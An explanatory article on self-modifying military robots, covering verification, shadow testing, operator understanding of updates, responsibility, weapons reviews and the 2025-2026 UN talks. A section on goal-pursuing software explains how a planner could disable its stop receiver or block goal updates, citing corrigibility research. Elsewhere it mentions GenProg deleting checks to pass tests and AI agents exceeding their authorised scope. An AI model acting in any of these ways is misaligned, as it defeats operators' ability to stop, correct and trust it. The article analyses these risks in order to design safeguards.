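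Writing the proofs used to be the main obstacle, but language models have made it much easier. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025) reports that models given formal specifications succeeded in writing programs with proofs for 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Models have improved since then, so these figures probably understate what models could do by late 2026. A failed attempt does little harm because the checker rejects it and the robot keeps its old routine, whereas a wrong patch that passes its tests ends up in use.

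The proof covers only what the policy requires. A routine that never moves the robot would satisfy the three rules above. People should write the policy, because software might choose one that is easy to satisfy, much as GenProg passed tests by deleting features. A proof about stopping distance also holds only while the brakes work as the proof assumes.

Proof-carrying code is least useful for recognition. Nobody can write a formula for what a military truck looks like, so no proof can show that a neural network recognizes trucks correctly. Tools can still prove narrow facts about the network, such as that slightly brightening a particular picture will not change its answer.

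### Changes only towards restraint

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed an "ethical adaptor" for armed robots. In a version he and Patrick Ulam simulated in 2009, a number they called "guilt" rises when an attack causes more unintended damage than the robot predicted. Each time the number passes a preset threshold, the robot loses the use of another class of weapon. The robot may restrict its own use of force but not extend it.

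The rule is easy to enforce for a single setting. If the example robot raises the score an object needs to count as a target from 0.8 to 0.9, it can engage only some of the objects it could engage before. But a retrained recogniser may reject some old targets and accept new ones. To prevent this from widening what the robot can engage, designers can keep the approved recogniser and let the robot engage an object only if both versions accept it. The robot then can't engage anything the approved version would reject, however badly the retraining goes.

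But restraint can be dangerous when a robot defends people. Suppose a gun protects a field hospital from attack drones, and its approved recogniser correctly accepts 95% of them as targets. A retrained version also accepts 95%, and the gun fires only when both versions accept. If their errors are independent, the gun would engage only about 90% of the drones. In an attack by 20 drones, it would fail to engage about two instead of one. If the retrained version accepted only 60%, it would fail to engage almost nine. The rule would allow either change, because the gun would engage fewer objects than before.

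Repeated small restrictions that the robot places on itself could eventually disarm it. An enemy could encourage this by making the robot's shots look like mistakes, for example by faking civilian damage after each one. People could set a minimum level of performance, below which the robot should return to the approved version rather than restrict itself further. They could also require the robot to warn those it protects whenever it restricts itself, so that they can take cover or bring in another weapon.

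Whether raising or lowering a threshold is safer also depends on the function. Requiring a higher score before a gun fires makes it safer for bystanders, while a mine-hunting drone is safer if it reports objects with lower scores. But if the drone's threshold is too low, sailors will have to check thousands of rocks and will start to miss mines themselves.

### A trial without authority

A robot can test new software in shadow mode, running it alongside the old version and giving both the same sensor data, but letting only the old version act. The robot records what the new version would have done, and people compare this with what the old version did before they approve the change. The trial is safe if the new version can't send commands or slow the old one down.

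Shadow mode works well for testing image recognition because both versions can classify the same image. It is less useful for steering, because the old version's choices determine what the robot sees next. If the old version turns right when the new one would have turned left, the next image shows what was on the right, and testers don't learn whether turning left would have worked.

Rare events also make testing slower. Suppose the mine-hunting drone encounters 500 objects a day and one in 1,000 is a mine. In six days, it would encounter 3,000 objects, which is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, but only about three would be mines. Encountering 299 mines, the number needed to support a claim that it misses no more than 1% of them, would take about 600 days. A navy could lay dummy mines to speed this up, but the dummies would have to resemble the enemy's mines.

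A person should decide when the trial ends. If the robot switched to the new version itself once the two versions had agreed often enough, the scheme would amount to a change plan that tested the new version only on situations the robot happened to encounter. Agreement would also be a poor criterion for approval, because the new version is supposed to correct some of the old one's mistakes.

### Assurance for software that changes every week

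Change plans and proofs cover one update at a time, but armed forces also have to keep track of a long series of updates. In their August 2026 white paper, Sofia and colleagues expect defence software to change weekly and AI models daily. They propose building up evidence of safety during normal engineering work instead of relying on one large audit at the end.

One proposal relies on an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. For an example robot, one claim is that it stops within five metres, supported partly by brake tests and the robot's weight. Another is that it recognises a person 20 metres away, supported by tests of the camera model. When the camera model changes, software follows the links and marks the second claim for retesting. It marks the first only if braking also depends on the camera. A person remains responsible for approving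 the result.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends similar records, with a timestamp on each piece of evidence and links to earlier versions. It also recommends comparing the safety of new versions with that of prior ones. The comparison should include the originally approved version, to catch gradual drift.

The approach depends on the links being complete. If each weekly update had a 1% chance of affecting a claim that the software left unmarked, the chance of at least one such error in a year would be about 41%. The whole robot would therefore still need periodic tests, though these need not delay each update.

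The white paper presents this as a programme of work. Sofia and colleagues rate their institute's modelling and testing tools at 5 to 6 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, based on civilian use. Nobody has yet demonstrated the modelling tools together with continuous assurance on a realistic defence system. The institute offers itself as a partner for building such systems, so it stands to gain from the proposal. But the basic idea is sound, because without a record of which evidence supports which claim, anyone approving weekly updates would have to retest everything or guess.

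### Why some changes should be forbidden

For some functions, banning changes is better than any of these schemes. A ban is much easier to enforce because the robot only has to compare a software fingerprint with the approved one, while a limit on behaviour depends on tests, assumptions and judgement. The FDA likewise notes that some changes may be unsuitable for a change plan on any device.

The case for restricting self-modification is strongest for the parts that enforce the other rules: the checking program, the test set, the public keys, the log and the run-time monitor. If a robot can edit its checking program, it can get around every limit the program enforces. A robot also gains little from changing a simple emergency stop in the field, and a mistake could leave nobody able to halt it.

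Under a ban on self-modification, a robot's fault remains until people can fix it. That can be deadly, as it was at Dhahran, but a ban would not have blocked the Patriot's corrected software or a restart. If people can deliver updates within days, they can usually rely on safe, already tested fallbacks until then. The drawback is much greater for a robot that will be out of contact for months, and an armed force may have to decide whether to send that robot at all.

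## Command and responsibility when a robot changes itself

Suppose the armed force sends the example robot out and lets its camera software retrain on pictures of snow. An operator still confirms each target before the gun fires. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026, in a story that NDTV carried, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The operator is a good safeguard only if they know where the software tends to go wrong, but they learned this from a version that had not yet retrained on snow.

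### What an operator knows about a version

Retraining can make a recogniser more accurate and still let more wrong targets past the operator. Suppose the approved recogniser marks 100 vehicles as military and is wrong about 20, all at dusk. The operator has learned to check carefully at dusk and rejects 18 of the 20. A retrained version is wrong about only 15, but ten of those mistakes happen in daylight, when the operator trusts it and catches only half. Even if the operator still catches nine in ten at dusk, an average of 5.5 wrong targets now get past, compared with two before.

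Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) produced this effect in a game, reported in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Online workers labelled 150 boxes as defective or not. Accepting an AI's recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while working out the answer without the AI earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn when the AI failed, for example on boxes that were both blue and square.

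In an experiment where workers judged boxes with an AI's help, an update after 75 boxes raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Workers' scores rose if the new version failed only on some of the boxes the old one had got wrong, such as small blue squares. If it failed on new kinds of box, they scored lower than they would have with no update. Unlike these workers, who could not judge a box without the AI, a soldier can look at a truck and judge it independently. But the workers found out at once whether each answer was right. An operator who confirms ten targets a week would need more than seven weeks to see 75, and might never learn which were mistakes.

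Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. It can be surprisingly low. When they retrained a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital on 5,000 examples instead of 200, a standard measure of its performance rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility score was only 0.40. They recommend adding a penalty during training:

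total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ protects more of what the user has learned, and a moderate one reduced accuracy only slightly in tests. People could set a minimum score in the robot's change plan. But calculating the score requires correct labels, and a robot alone in the snow has few correct labels for targets.

Operators can't rely on noticing that a robot has changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, had 252 people match American Civil War portraits with face recognition software, which sometimes switched between an old model and a much better one without telling them. After each round, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the round before, and they were right 48.9% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of answers when the model had changed and in 62% when it had not, so their answers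 were useless for detecting a change. The number of candidates returned was a visible clue, averaging about 20 with the new model and 378 with the old one. The photographs usually changed between rounds, which made comparison difficult, but the scenes in front of a robot change too.

### Notice, version display and retraining

How people learn of an update affects how well they judge it. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked people to correct a simulated agent on a grid and then choose between its old and new versions. The study analysed data from 280 participants, who knew that an update could make the agent worse. Those who watched both versions replay the scene they had just corrected judged 42% of the harmful updates correctly, compared with 72.7% among those who watched both versions in a scene where their scores differed most.

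The group that saw the familiar scene still felt better informed about the effect of its feedback, so asking operators whether they understand an update is a poor test of whether they do. Kim (2024), in *Driver’s mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, found something similar with a collision-warning system for cars. Drivers who had tried it were more confident but understood it no better. Trying a different system, which helped to control the car, did improve understanding. None of these participants were soldiers at work, so the percentages may not carry over to a military unit.

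For the example robot, good notice would show side by side the pictures on which the two recognisers disagree, starting with the farm trailer. An operator who sees only "recogniser updated" knows to be careful but not in which cases. After the link returns, the gun should stay locked until the operator has reviewed these pictures and someone with authority has approved the new version.

The version display should be on the screen where the operator confirms targets. It should show when nothing has changed, because participants in the study by Mohanty and colleagues often imagined changes. An operator with four robots needs a separate display for each, because the robots may no longer be alike.

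An armed force also has to decide which changes call for new training. Gaspar, Carney and Mason, in *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates*, measure how an update alters the connections among a driver-assistance system's parts and its driver. They suggest this measure could show when drivers need more training, but their only example is a pair of cruise control systems. Training time also limits how often a robot can usefully change. If each version takes half a day of practice, a robot that retrains every night takes up half its operator's working time. It would be better to combine a month's changes into one release, which people could also test properly.

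### Who can approve a change without a link

While the link is down, the operator cannot review changes, so people have to decide beforehand which ones may take effect. The robot is a poor choice to approve its own changes because its approval is not an independent check. The only other possible approver is a commander who delegated authority before the mission, and without that delegation nobody has approved the change.

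Permission for a robot to change itself has to be much narrower than the authority that commanders routinely delegate to people. A patrol leader who has been told what to do if the radio fails can notice that the instruction no longer makes sense, and a court can punish a leader who ignores the law. A robot checks only the conditions that somebody wrote down, so its permission should specify the function, the kind of change, the area and when it expires.

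The end time is probably the most important of these. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible official could not authorise an AI agent that may act unpredictably unless there were some way to limit and revoke its authority. A commander can't revoke permission by radio when the robot can't receive signals, so the permission has to expire automatically.

A commander can't pass on authority they don't have. An infantry captain can accept the risk that a robot on three wheels gets stuck, but is in no position to judge whether 1,000 test pictures were enough for a neural network. The Pentagon's software instruction also requires a person to approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions, and a general permission signed the week before is not a review of the code. The captain should therefore be able to switch on only the kinds of change that engineers and officials have already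 examined. For the example robot, that might mean three-wheel driving and a longer camera exposure for 48 hours. Nobody should be able to authorise a new target recogniser this way, because no one qualified to judge it can see it.

### Refusing, returning or carrying on with less

A robot that refuses a change can still be unsafe. The example robot's approved camera software makes mistakes in snow. If the robot rejects the retrained version and otherwise carries on as before, it is using approved software in snow, where testers never tried it.

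Returning to base gets the robot to people who can repair it, but the way back may be harder than the way out. With one motor dead, the example robot can't climb a 13-degree slope that it drove down on the way out. A returning robot may also lead the enemy to its unit. And if every robot returns to base when it loses contact, an enemy can clear a whole sector of robots by jamming their communications.

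In a reduced mode, the robot does only what it can still do safely. The example robot would lock its gun, avoid slopes above 11 degrees, treat unfamiliar ground as impassable, and slow from 5 metres per second to 3.6 in case its brakes are weaker than usual. Over six kilometres, the lower speed adds about eight minutes, a minor delay unless the robot is carrying a casualty under fire.

Reduced mode is usually the best first response, provided that testers have tried it, because otherwise it adds another untested configuration. In that mode, the robot can return if its map shows a route it can still manage, or stop under cover and wait. However, locking a gun that protects a field hospital from drones leaves the patients exposed. If snow has not affected the gun's approved recogniser, the gun should keep using that version within its usual limits.

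### What a robot should be unable to alter

Some parts should stay out of the robot's reach in every mode, whatever a commander has delegated. The danger is easiest to see in changes that look like sensible housekeeping:

| Part | Why the robot must not alter it | A harmless-looking change that would damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | People need it most when the other checks have failed | The receiver sleeps between signals to save power |
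| Recognition of lawful commanders | An enemy could otherwise give the robot valid orders | After weeks of jamming, the robot accepts orders with incomplete signatures |
| Limits on force | They contain the harm from a bad recogniser | The gun's permitted arc widens because targets keep appearing just outside it |
| Event records | Without them, nobody can establish what changed, when, or with whose permission | The robot deletes old entries to free storage |
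| Component that checks updates | Control of this part gives control of all the others | The robot skips the slowest test because its battery is low |

People need to be able to change who can command a robot. If a commander is captured, the unit has to remove that person's key and add a successor's. The robot can accept such an order if other authorised people have signed it, but it should have no way to add a key or relax the signature requirement by itself.

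Write protection alone is not enough to keep a stop command working, because software can disable the command without editing it. It can drain the battery that powers the receiver, overload the processor that handles the signal, or drive the robot behind a hill that blocks the signal. The stop command therefore needs its own processor and power supply, and a timer that halts the robot after a set period without contact, unless the robot's orders allow a longer period.

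### When the software pursues a goal

The changes in the table could all happen by accident. Researchers have also worried that software planning towards a goal may make them because they help it reach that goal.

Suppose a planning program on an unarmed version of the robot scores each possible future by the number of crates delivered. The robot delivers ten crates on a normal day and five on a day when someone stops it, which happens one day in five. The planner calculates an expected score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 crates a day if the stop command works, and ten if the receiver is switched off. If switching off the receiver is among its options, the planner will choose it solely because that scores higher.

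An obvious fix is to credit the robot with five extra crates whenever someone stops it. Both options are then worth ten, so the planner has no reason to prefer the receiver on or off. If switching it off saves enough power to deliver an extra tenth of a crate, the planner will do that. With a credit of six, a stopped day is worth 11, and the planner has a reason to provoke people into stopping the robot. Nate Soares and colleagues studied such problems in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted an agent that shuts down on command, doesn't manipulate the people who give the command, and keeps both properties when it changes itself or builds another agent. None of the schemes they examined achieved all of this.

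The same reasoning can lead a planner to preserve its goal. If the unit sends an update that tells the robot to carry wounded soldiers instead of crates, the current goal gives that future a score of nearly zero, so the planner has a reason to block the update. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent which judges changes by its current goal will not choose to alter that goal.

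Tom Everitt and colleagues examined when such results hold in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They distinguish changes to an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) from changes to its utility function (the measure of what it pursues). They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present goal. An agent that judged a change by the goal it would have afterwards could adopt a goal that is always satisfied. But "harmless" means only that the agent keeps the goal it was given, so a planner that counts crates and ignores stop commands would keep that defect.

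The worry applies to software with three features: it compares possible futures, its model of the world includes people stopping or updating it, and it can act on the parts used to do so. The example robot's three-wheel controller and terrain recogniser have neither of the first two features. They adjust numbers to reduce a current error, and can break a safety function only by accident, as GenProg did when it deleted checks to pass tests. Removing the third feature helps with any design. In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent with only one policy available can't modify its policy, so it is an ordinary agent.

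Robots controlled by language models fall somewhere in between, because they can plan and write code but don't maximise an explicit score as the proofs assume. AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in 2026, which is reason enough to restrict what such software can access, whether or not the theory explains those cases. The theory adds nothing to the ordinary reasons for testing a robot that only rebalances its motors.

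### Who answers for the result

Suppose a captain permits overnight retraining so that a robot will recognise ditches. The same software marks targets. In the morning it marks a farm trailer as a truck, the operator confirms the target, and the robot's gun kills a farmer.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. Once a machine changes its own rules through experience, its maker and operator may no longer be able to predict or control it, so it seems unfair to blame them.

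Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered three candidates for blame if an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, and found a problem with each. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose unexpected targets, the commander's orders did not determine which target it chose, and the machine can't be meaningfully punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that fighting a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death, and concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

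The best reply is that whoever authorises self-modification answers for its foreseeable results. Blycha and colleagues point out that in negligence law, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens need not be. They cite *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and an explosion burned him. The House of Lords found for the boy because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

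On this reasoning, the captain can't plead that nobody knew what the recogniser would learn. An official who permits unpredictable changes to a gun knowingly accepts that risk, and a wrong target is the kind of harm to expect from an untested recogniser.

The reply works less well for punishment than for compensation. Negligence may be enough to make a state pay the farmer's family, but courts generally convict people of war crimes only if they acted with intent or knowledge, though some have accepted recklessness. Sparrow was mainly concerned with blame for war crimes, so part of the responsibility gap he described remains. It is narrower than he suggested, because an officer who knowingly lets an untested recogniser control a gun may well be reckless.

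Blame also has to fall on the right person. The captain approved retraining for ditches and may not have known that the targeting function used the same software. If the engineers knew, most of the responsibility is theirs unless they warned the captain, in which case it is the captain's. The operator is the easiest person to blame because they pressed the button, but they deserve little blame if the screen didn't show that the recogniser had changed.

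US targeting doctrine, as quoted in NDTV's story, makes commanders responsible for "priorities, effects, and timing" in their area, whatever automated tool they use. The commander is therefore the first person to question, but Sparrow's complaint about fairness still stands. Holding a commander responsible is fair only if they knew which changes the robot could make and had the power to forbid them.

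Strict liability would make the state pay for any wrongful harm from a self-modified robot, whether or not anyone was careless. Blycha and colleagues call it an open legal question for AI agents generally, and warn that liability nobody can manage or insure could discourage their use. Some discouragement would be welcome for a gun that rewrites its own target recogniser. Strict liability would not settle whether anyone deserves punishment. If an enemy had secretly taught the robot to misread trailers despite reasonable precautions, there might be nobody on the robot's own side who does.

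## Legal review of changed weapons and proposed international limits

Before armed forces use a new or modified weapon, their state's lawyers are supposed to carry out a weapons review to determine whether the forces can use it lawfully. If the weapon retrains its own target recogniser every night, the lawyers have to decide how much the recogniser may change from the version they approved before they must review it again.

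### Who has to review a weapon

The main treaty rule is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain and France have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not, and lawyers don't generally regard Article 36 as customary law, which can bind states that haven't joined a treaty.

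The protocol sets no procedure for a review, and no outside body checks the result. Only a handful of states have said publicly that they carry out reviews.

The United States is one of them, and its practice is older than the protocol. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* explains that Pentagon Directive 2311.01 requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. The lawyers ask whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a category that the law bans. They may also recommend restrictions on its use or extra training. This review is separate from the senior officials' review under Directive 3000.09.

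Under US Army Regulation 27-53, if soldiers in the field modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion lapses and the Army's National Security Law Division has to write a new one. The opinion should also lapse when a robot makes such a change by retraining itself, even though a robot is not a soldier, because the Pentagon directive covers modified weapons regardless of who or what modifies them, and the effects on a civilian are the same.

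### When a software change makes a weapon new

Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, holds that an update can make a weapon legally new if it changes how the weapon selects or engages targets, largely regardless of how many lines of code change. Using the same software in a different environment or against a different class of target can also make the weapon legally new. The chambers admits that nobody has settled how much change is needed. It advertises legal advice to arms manufacturers, so it stands to gain from frequent reviews, but the Red Cross took a similar position in its 2006 guide to weapons reviews.

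Switching the example robot to spare motor electronics doesn't affect its choice of targets, so it needs no new legal opinion. Lowering the score at which an object counts as a target from 0.8 to 0.7 changes only one number, but it adds objects that the lawyers never considered. Retraining the recogniser on snow may add some objects and exclude others, and the lawyers can't tell which without test results.

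Autonomy also widens what lawyers have to examine. The person holding a rifle distinguishes soldiers from civilians, so a review of the rifle doesn't have to cover that. If software chooses the target, the review has to cover whether the software can make the distinction well enough. The law sets no numerical threshold for this. The standards for people are "reasonable belief", "reasonable certainty" and the like, and states have not agreed on an error rate that would correspond to either. A legal opinion on a retrained recogniser therefore depends on test evidence that the retraining has weakened.

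### Tyres on tanks

Lawyers and engineers at a symposium in May 2025 worked through a difficult case in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the other side's autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks. A software update could fix this, but it may have to reach the weapons within hours because the enemy keeps changing its tricks. Colonel Andrew McKee, the senior lawyer of US Army Europe-Africa, and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, who teaches law at West Point, ask in their Lieber Institute article when such an update needs a new legal review.

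An update meant only to help a weapon find tanks can still raise a legal problem. The software may learn to treat tyres as a sign of a tank, and farmers use old tyres to weigh down the sheets over their silage. Suppose a sector contains 10 tyre-covered tanks and 200 silage heaps. The old version finds one of the tanks and ignores the heaps. The new version finds nine tanks but also mistakes 2% of the heaps, or four, for tanks, so almost a third of the objects it marks are civilian.

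Even if the unit's drones photographed 149 silage heaps and the new version rejected them all, the unit could claim with 95% confidence only that the new version accepts no more than 2% of heaps, which still allows for the four mistakes.

While a review delays the new version, the old one keeps failing to recognise tanks with tyres on them. This is a military disadvantage, but it is not unlawful, and soldiers can still recognise and target these tanks themselves. The pressure to skip the review is greatest for weapons that no person can reach or replace.

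McKee and Colclough think that the Army's central office can't keep up with changes as fast as those in Ukraine, and they suggest three remedies. One is to let lawyers in the units carry out the first review, with final approval moving up the legal chain as the weapon matures. Lower levels could have more authority to approve weapons during combat operations. This would be the fastest arrangement, because the lawyer is already with the unit. However, the lawyer probably knows little about neural networks and also advises the commander, who wants the weapon back the same day.

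Another option is to delegate some reviews to a theatre headquarters, such as Europe's. The central office would review the basic weapon, and the theatre's lawyers would review modifications. A theatre headquarters could employ a few specialists and would see reports from many units, so it might learn from one brigade that the tyre update marks silage heaps before another brigade installs it. McKee and Colclough add that the Army should define a substantial modification more strictly, including when retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics needs another review, but they don't propose a definition.

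The last remedy keeps decisions centralised but creates a board that can set priorities and fast-track urgent cases, with AI helping to screen requests. Specialists would then judge similar updates consistently. But the queue would return if many units sent in an update every day, and if the screening program classed the tyre update as minor, the lawyers might never see it.

Delegation to the theatre looks best, provided that the first review states which modifications the theatre may approve. For the tank recogniser, the review might allow training on new pictures of camouflage as long as the weapon accepts no more civilian objects as targets on a fixed test set than before. The version that marks four silage heaps would fail if the test set included silage heaps. All three remedies speed up legal review, but lawyers will still have to guess if nobody gives them test results.

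### Reviewing a weapon that keeps learning

In the tyre case, a lawyer can review the update before it is installed, but a weapon that learns in the field changes before anyone can review the change. A single review before deployment would have to cover everything the weapon might encounter, what it might learn as a result, and whether each outcome would be lawful. That is probably impossible unless the weapon's learning is very tightly constrained, so many lawyers now favour repeated reviews while the weapon is in service.

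Repeated reviews have a legal weakness because Article 36 concerns a weapon's future use. If a weapon learns something on Monday and fires on Wednesday, but isn't reviewed until Friday, it has fired in a state that no lawyer had examined. Field reviews satisfy the article only if each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. If the weapon can learn riskier things, reviews must be more frequent or its learning more tightly limited.

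Suppose the lawyers approve a robot that wrongly marks 0.5% of farm vehicles and would reject one that marks 1.5%. If a night's training can raise that error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, the robot could reach the limit after ten nights, so the lawyers must review it again by then or it must stop learning. A robot on a two-week mission without contact would have to freeze its recogniser for the last four days.

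The 0.1 is the weak point in this calculation, because engineers can't predict from limits on a model's weights how many more farm vehicles it will mark. If they can't support the figure, the lawyers can't say how long their approval lasts, so the safe interval is zero.

Some lawyers would exempt learning from new review if it only helps a weapon pursue the same goal more efficiently. A gun that learns to aim ahead of a moving target would need no new review, but one that learns to fire closer to civilians than the original review assumed would need one. The distinction works only if it depends on the risk to civilians rather than the goal, because a robot that starts to mark farm trailers is still pursuing its old goal of finding military trucks.

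Similarly, the British military lawyer William Boothby would accept a weapon that learns to detect civilians more reliably, but not one that learns to loosen limits that reflect the law. For cases in between, he wants tests of how the learning is limited and what it can lead to.

Reviewers would also need regular access to weapons in combat and expert help near the front. Robots that learn separately would each need their own review, though automatic reports of each robot's changes would help reviewers decide which to examine first.

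### Whether learning could make weapons more lawful

Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, defends learning weapons because a future one might weigh far more information than a person could before an attack, and so might spare more civilians. She therefore opposes a blanket rule that a person must approve every attack or always be able to override the weapon. She prefers the legal scholar Alan Schuller's test, under which a learning weapon is lawful if its compliance with the law of war is reasonably predictable. She adds that if designers can program a weapon to minimise harm to civilians, the principle of military necessity requires them to make its compliance as predictable as they can.

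The possibility is worth taking seriously because tired and frightened soldiers also make mistakes. But one of Hua's main examples of successful learning is AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Each game had a clear winner under the rules, whereas a robot gets no such clear result for the targets it destroys, and it can minimise civilian harm only if it can measure that harm.

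Hua's argument is also about who approves attacks, not who approves changes to the weapon, so a state could accept it completely and still freeze each version until people had reviewed it. Meeting Schuller's test practically requires this, because nobody can call a recogniser's behaviour reasonably predictable an hour after it has retrained itself on unfamiliar images.

### Tying permission to the reviewed version

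Blycha and colleagues propose that a weapon's legal review should expire when the weapon changes. A register would identify each autonomous weapon's model and record whether the model is fixed, has numbered versions or has a state that can be verified cryptographically. The legal review would apply to that registered state. If any later check found an unauthorised learning update, the weapon's permission to act would be withdrawn or narrowed.

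This answers a question that Article 36 leaves open, because the approval would apply to a specific version and not to everything with the same name. But a change would be discovered only at the next check. For a robot without a link, Blycha and colleagues would load limits on area, time and target types before launch. The robot's authority would lapse outside those limits, but within them it could still fire with an unreviewed recogniser. The lock described earlier would prevent this by disabling the gun as soon as the recogniser's fingerprint changes. Blycha and colleagues list testing of their scheme as an open question.

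Pump Court Chambers recommends a more modest step that any manufacturer could adopt now, which is to use version control, change logs and tests to provide evidence of what each update changed and what it left unchanged. Lawyers could then assess the tyre update without repeating the whole review.

### China's "evolution" criterion and the Red Cross position

Each state reviews the legality of its own weapons, which is one reason many governments want common limits. They have discussed such limits since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers.

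China brought learning into the discussion in a 2018 position paper. It listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind: they are lethal, they act without human control for the whole task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they evolve. By evolution, China meant that a weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. In 2022 it used the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

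If a weapon must have all five characteristics on China's list to be prohibited, the list forbids almost nothing. A state could let a gun rewrite its own target recogniser and avoid the ban by fitting an off switch. Making evolution a separate ground for prohibition would cover more weapons, but China's wording refers to a weapon expanding its abilities, so it would still not cover the most likely danger, which is a weapon getting worse at its existing job, such as a recogniser that starts to mistake trailers for trucks. The French ethics committee's phrase, a weapon that changes its operating rules beyond a set framework, is easier to apply because people can write the framework down and compare the weapon with it.

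The Turkish news site Anews reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. In a paper for the August 2026 talks, the ICRC (2026) also recommended limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature". A tank meets this definition whether or not it has tyres on it, but a farm trailer carrying shells is a military objective only because of its use, so under this rule an autonomous weapon should never attack it.

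A weapon that retrains itself on whatever it encounters is an obvious candidate for the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, although predictability is a matter of degree and a state could claim that its weapon learns only within known bounds. Hua would permit learning weapons that are reasonably predictable. This is closer to the ICRC's position than it sounds, and in practice the two differ over how much evidence of predictability a state would have to produce. The restriction on targets is easier to apply. It wouldn't stop a retrained recogniser from mistaking a trailer for a tank, but it would prevent a state from defending the attack by claiming that the trailer might have been carrying shells.

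### What the expert group wrote about learning

A group of government experts (GGE) worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), proposes that states ensure a weapon can't significantly modify its "mission parameters", "including through real-time machine learning", without human intervention.

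The phrase "mission parameters" is not defined. It would presumably cover target types, area and duration, so a robot could not decide to hunt for trucks in the next valley or for another day. It may not cover retraining, because the example robot's orders still read "military trucks in this area until dusk" after it has learned to count trailers as trucks.

Under another clause in the draft, which fits that case better, states should review any modification that significantly changes how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. The draft doesn't limit this to changes made by people, and an overnight retraining of the recogniser clearly qualifies. A third clause prohibits using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. Together, these clauses would leave little room for a weapon that picks its own targets and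 retrains without supervision.

The draft clauses have two large gaps. First, the first two clauses use "should", which creates no firm obligation. Second, the draft covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. An operator confirms each target for the example robot, so the robot would fall outside the draft even if it retrained its recogniser every night without the operator knowing.

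The final report may not keep the December wording. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists three later drafts and then the final report, which the group adopted on 4 September 2026. According to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, the chair told delegates on 3 September that he had used the term "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. He was discussing a paragraph that, judging by its position, is probably the one on self-modification. "Material" doesn't set a threshold either, so it could still allow the gradual drift in which no single night's training makes a material difference.

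The chair had also removed a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that can't comply with the law of war, because some delegations had refused to accept "shall" and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis for going forward. The deletion matters for self-modifying weapons because a rule that applies only to use lets a state build and store a learning weapon and decide during a war whether to switch the learning on.

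### The review conference of November 2026

The parties to the convention met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had asked them for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

They did not get it. Early on 21 November, after overnight talks, the conference gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. Anews reports that the group will continue to develop an instrument and recommend in 2028 whether it should be a binding protocol or take another legal form. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead.

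The convention works by consensus, which gives any state a veto. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter rules. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia had already explained its view at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions, expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm, and wants each state to decide how people should control them.

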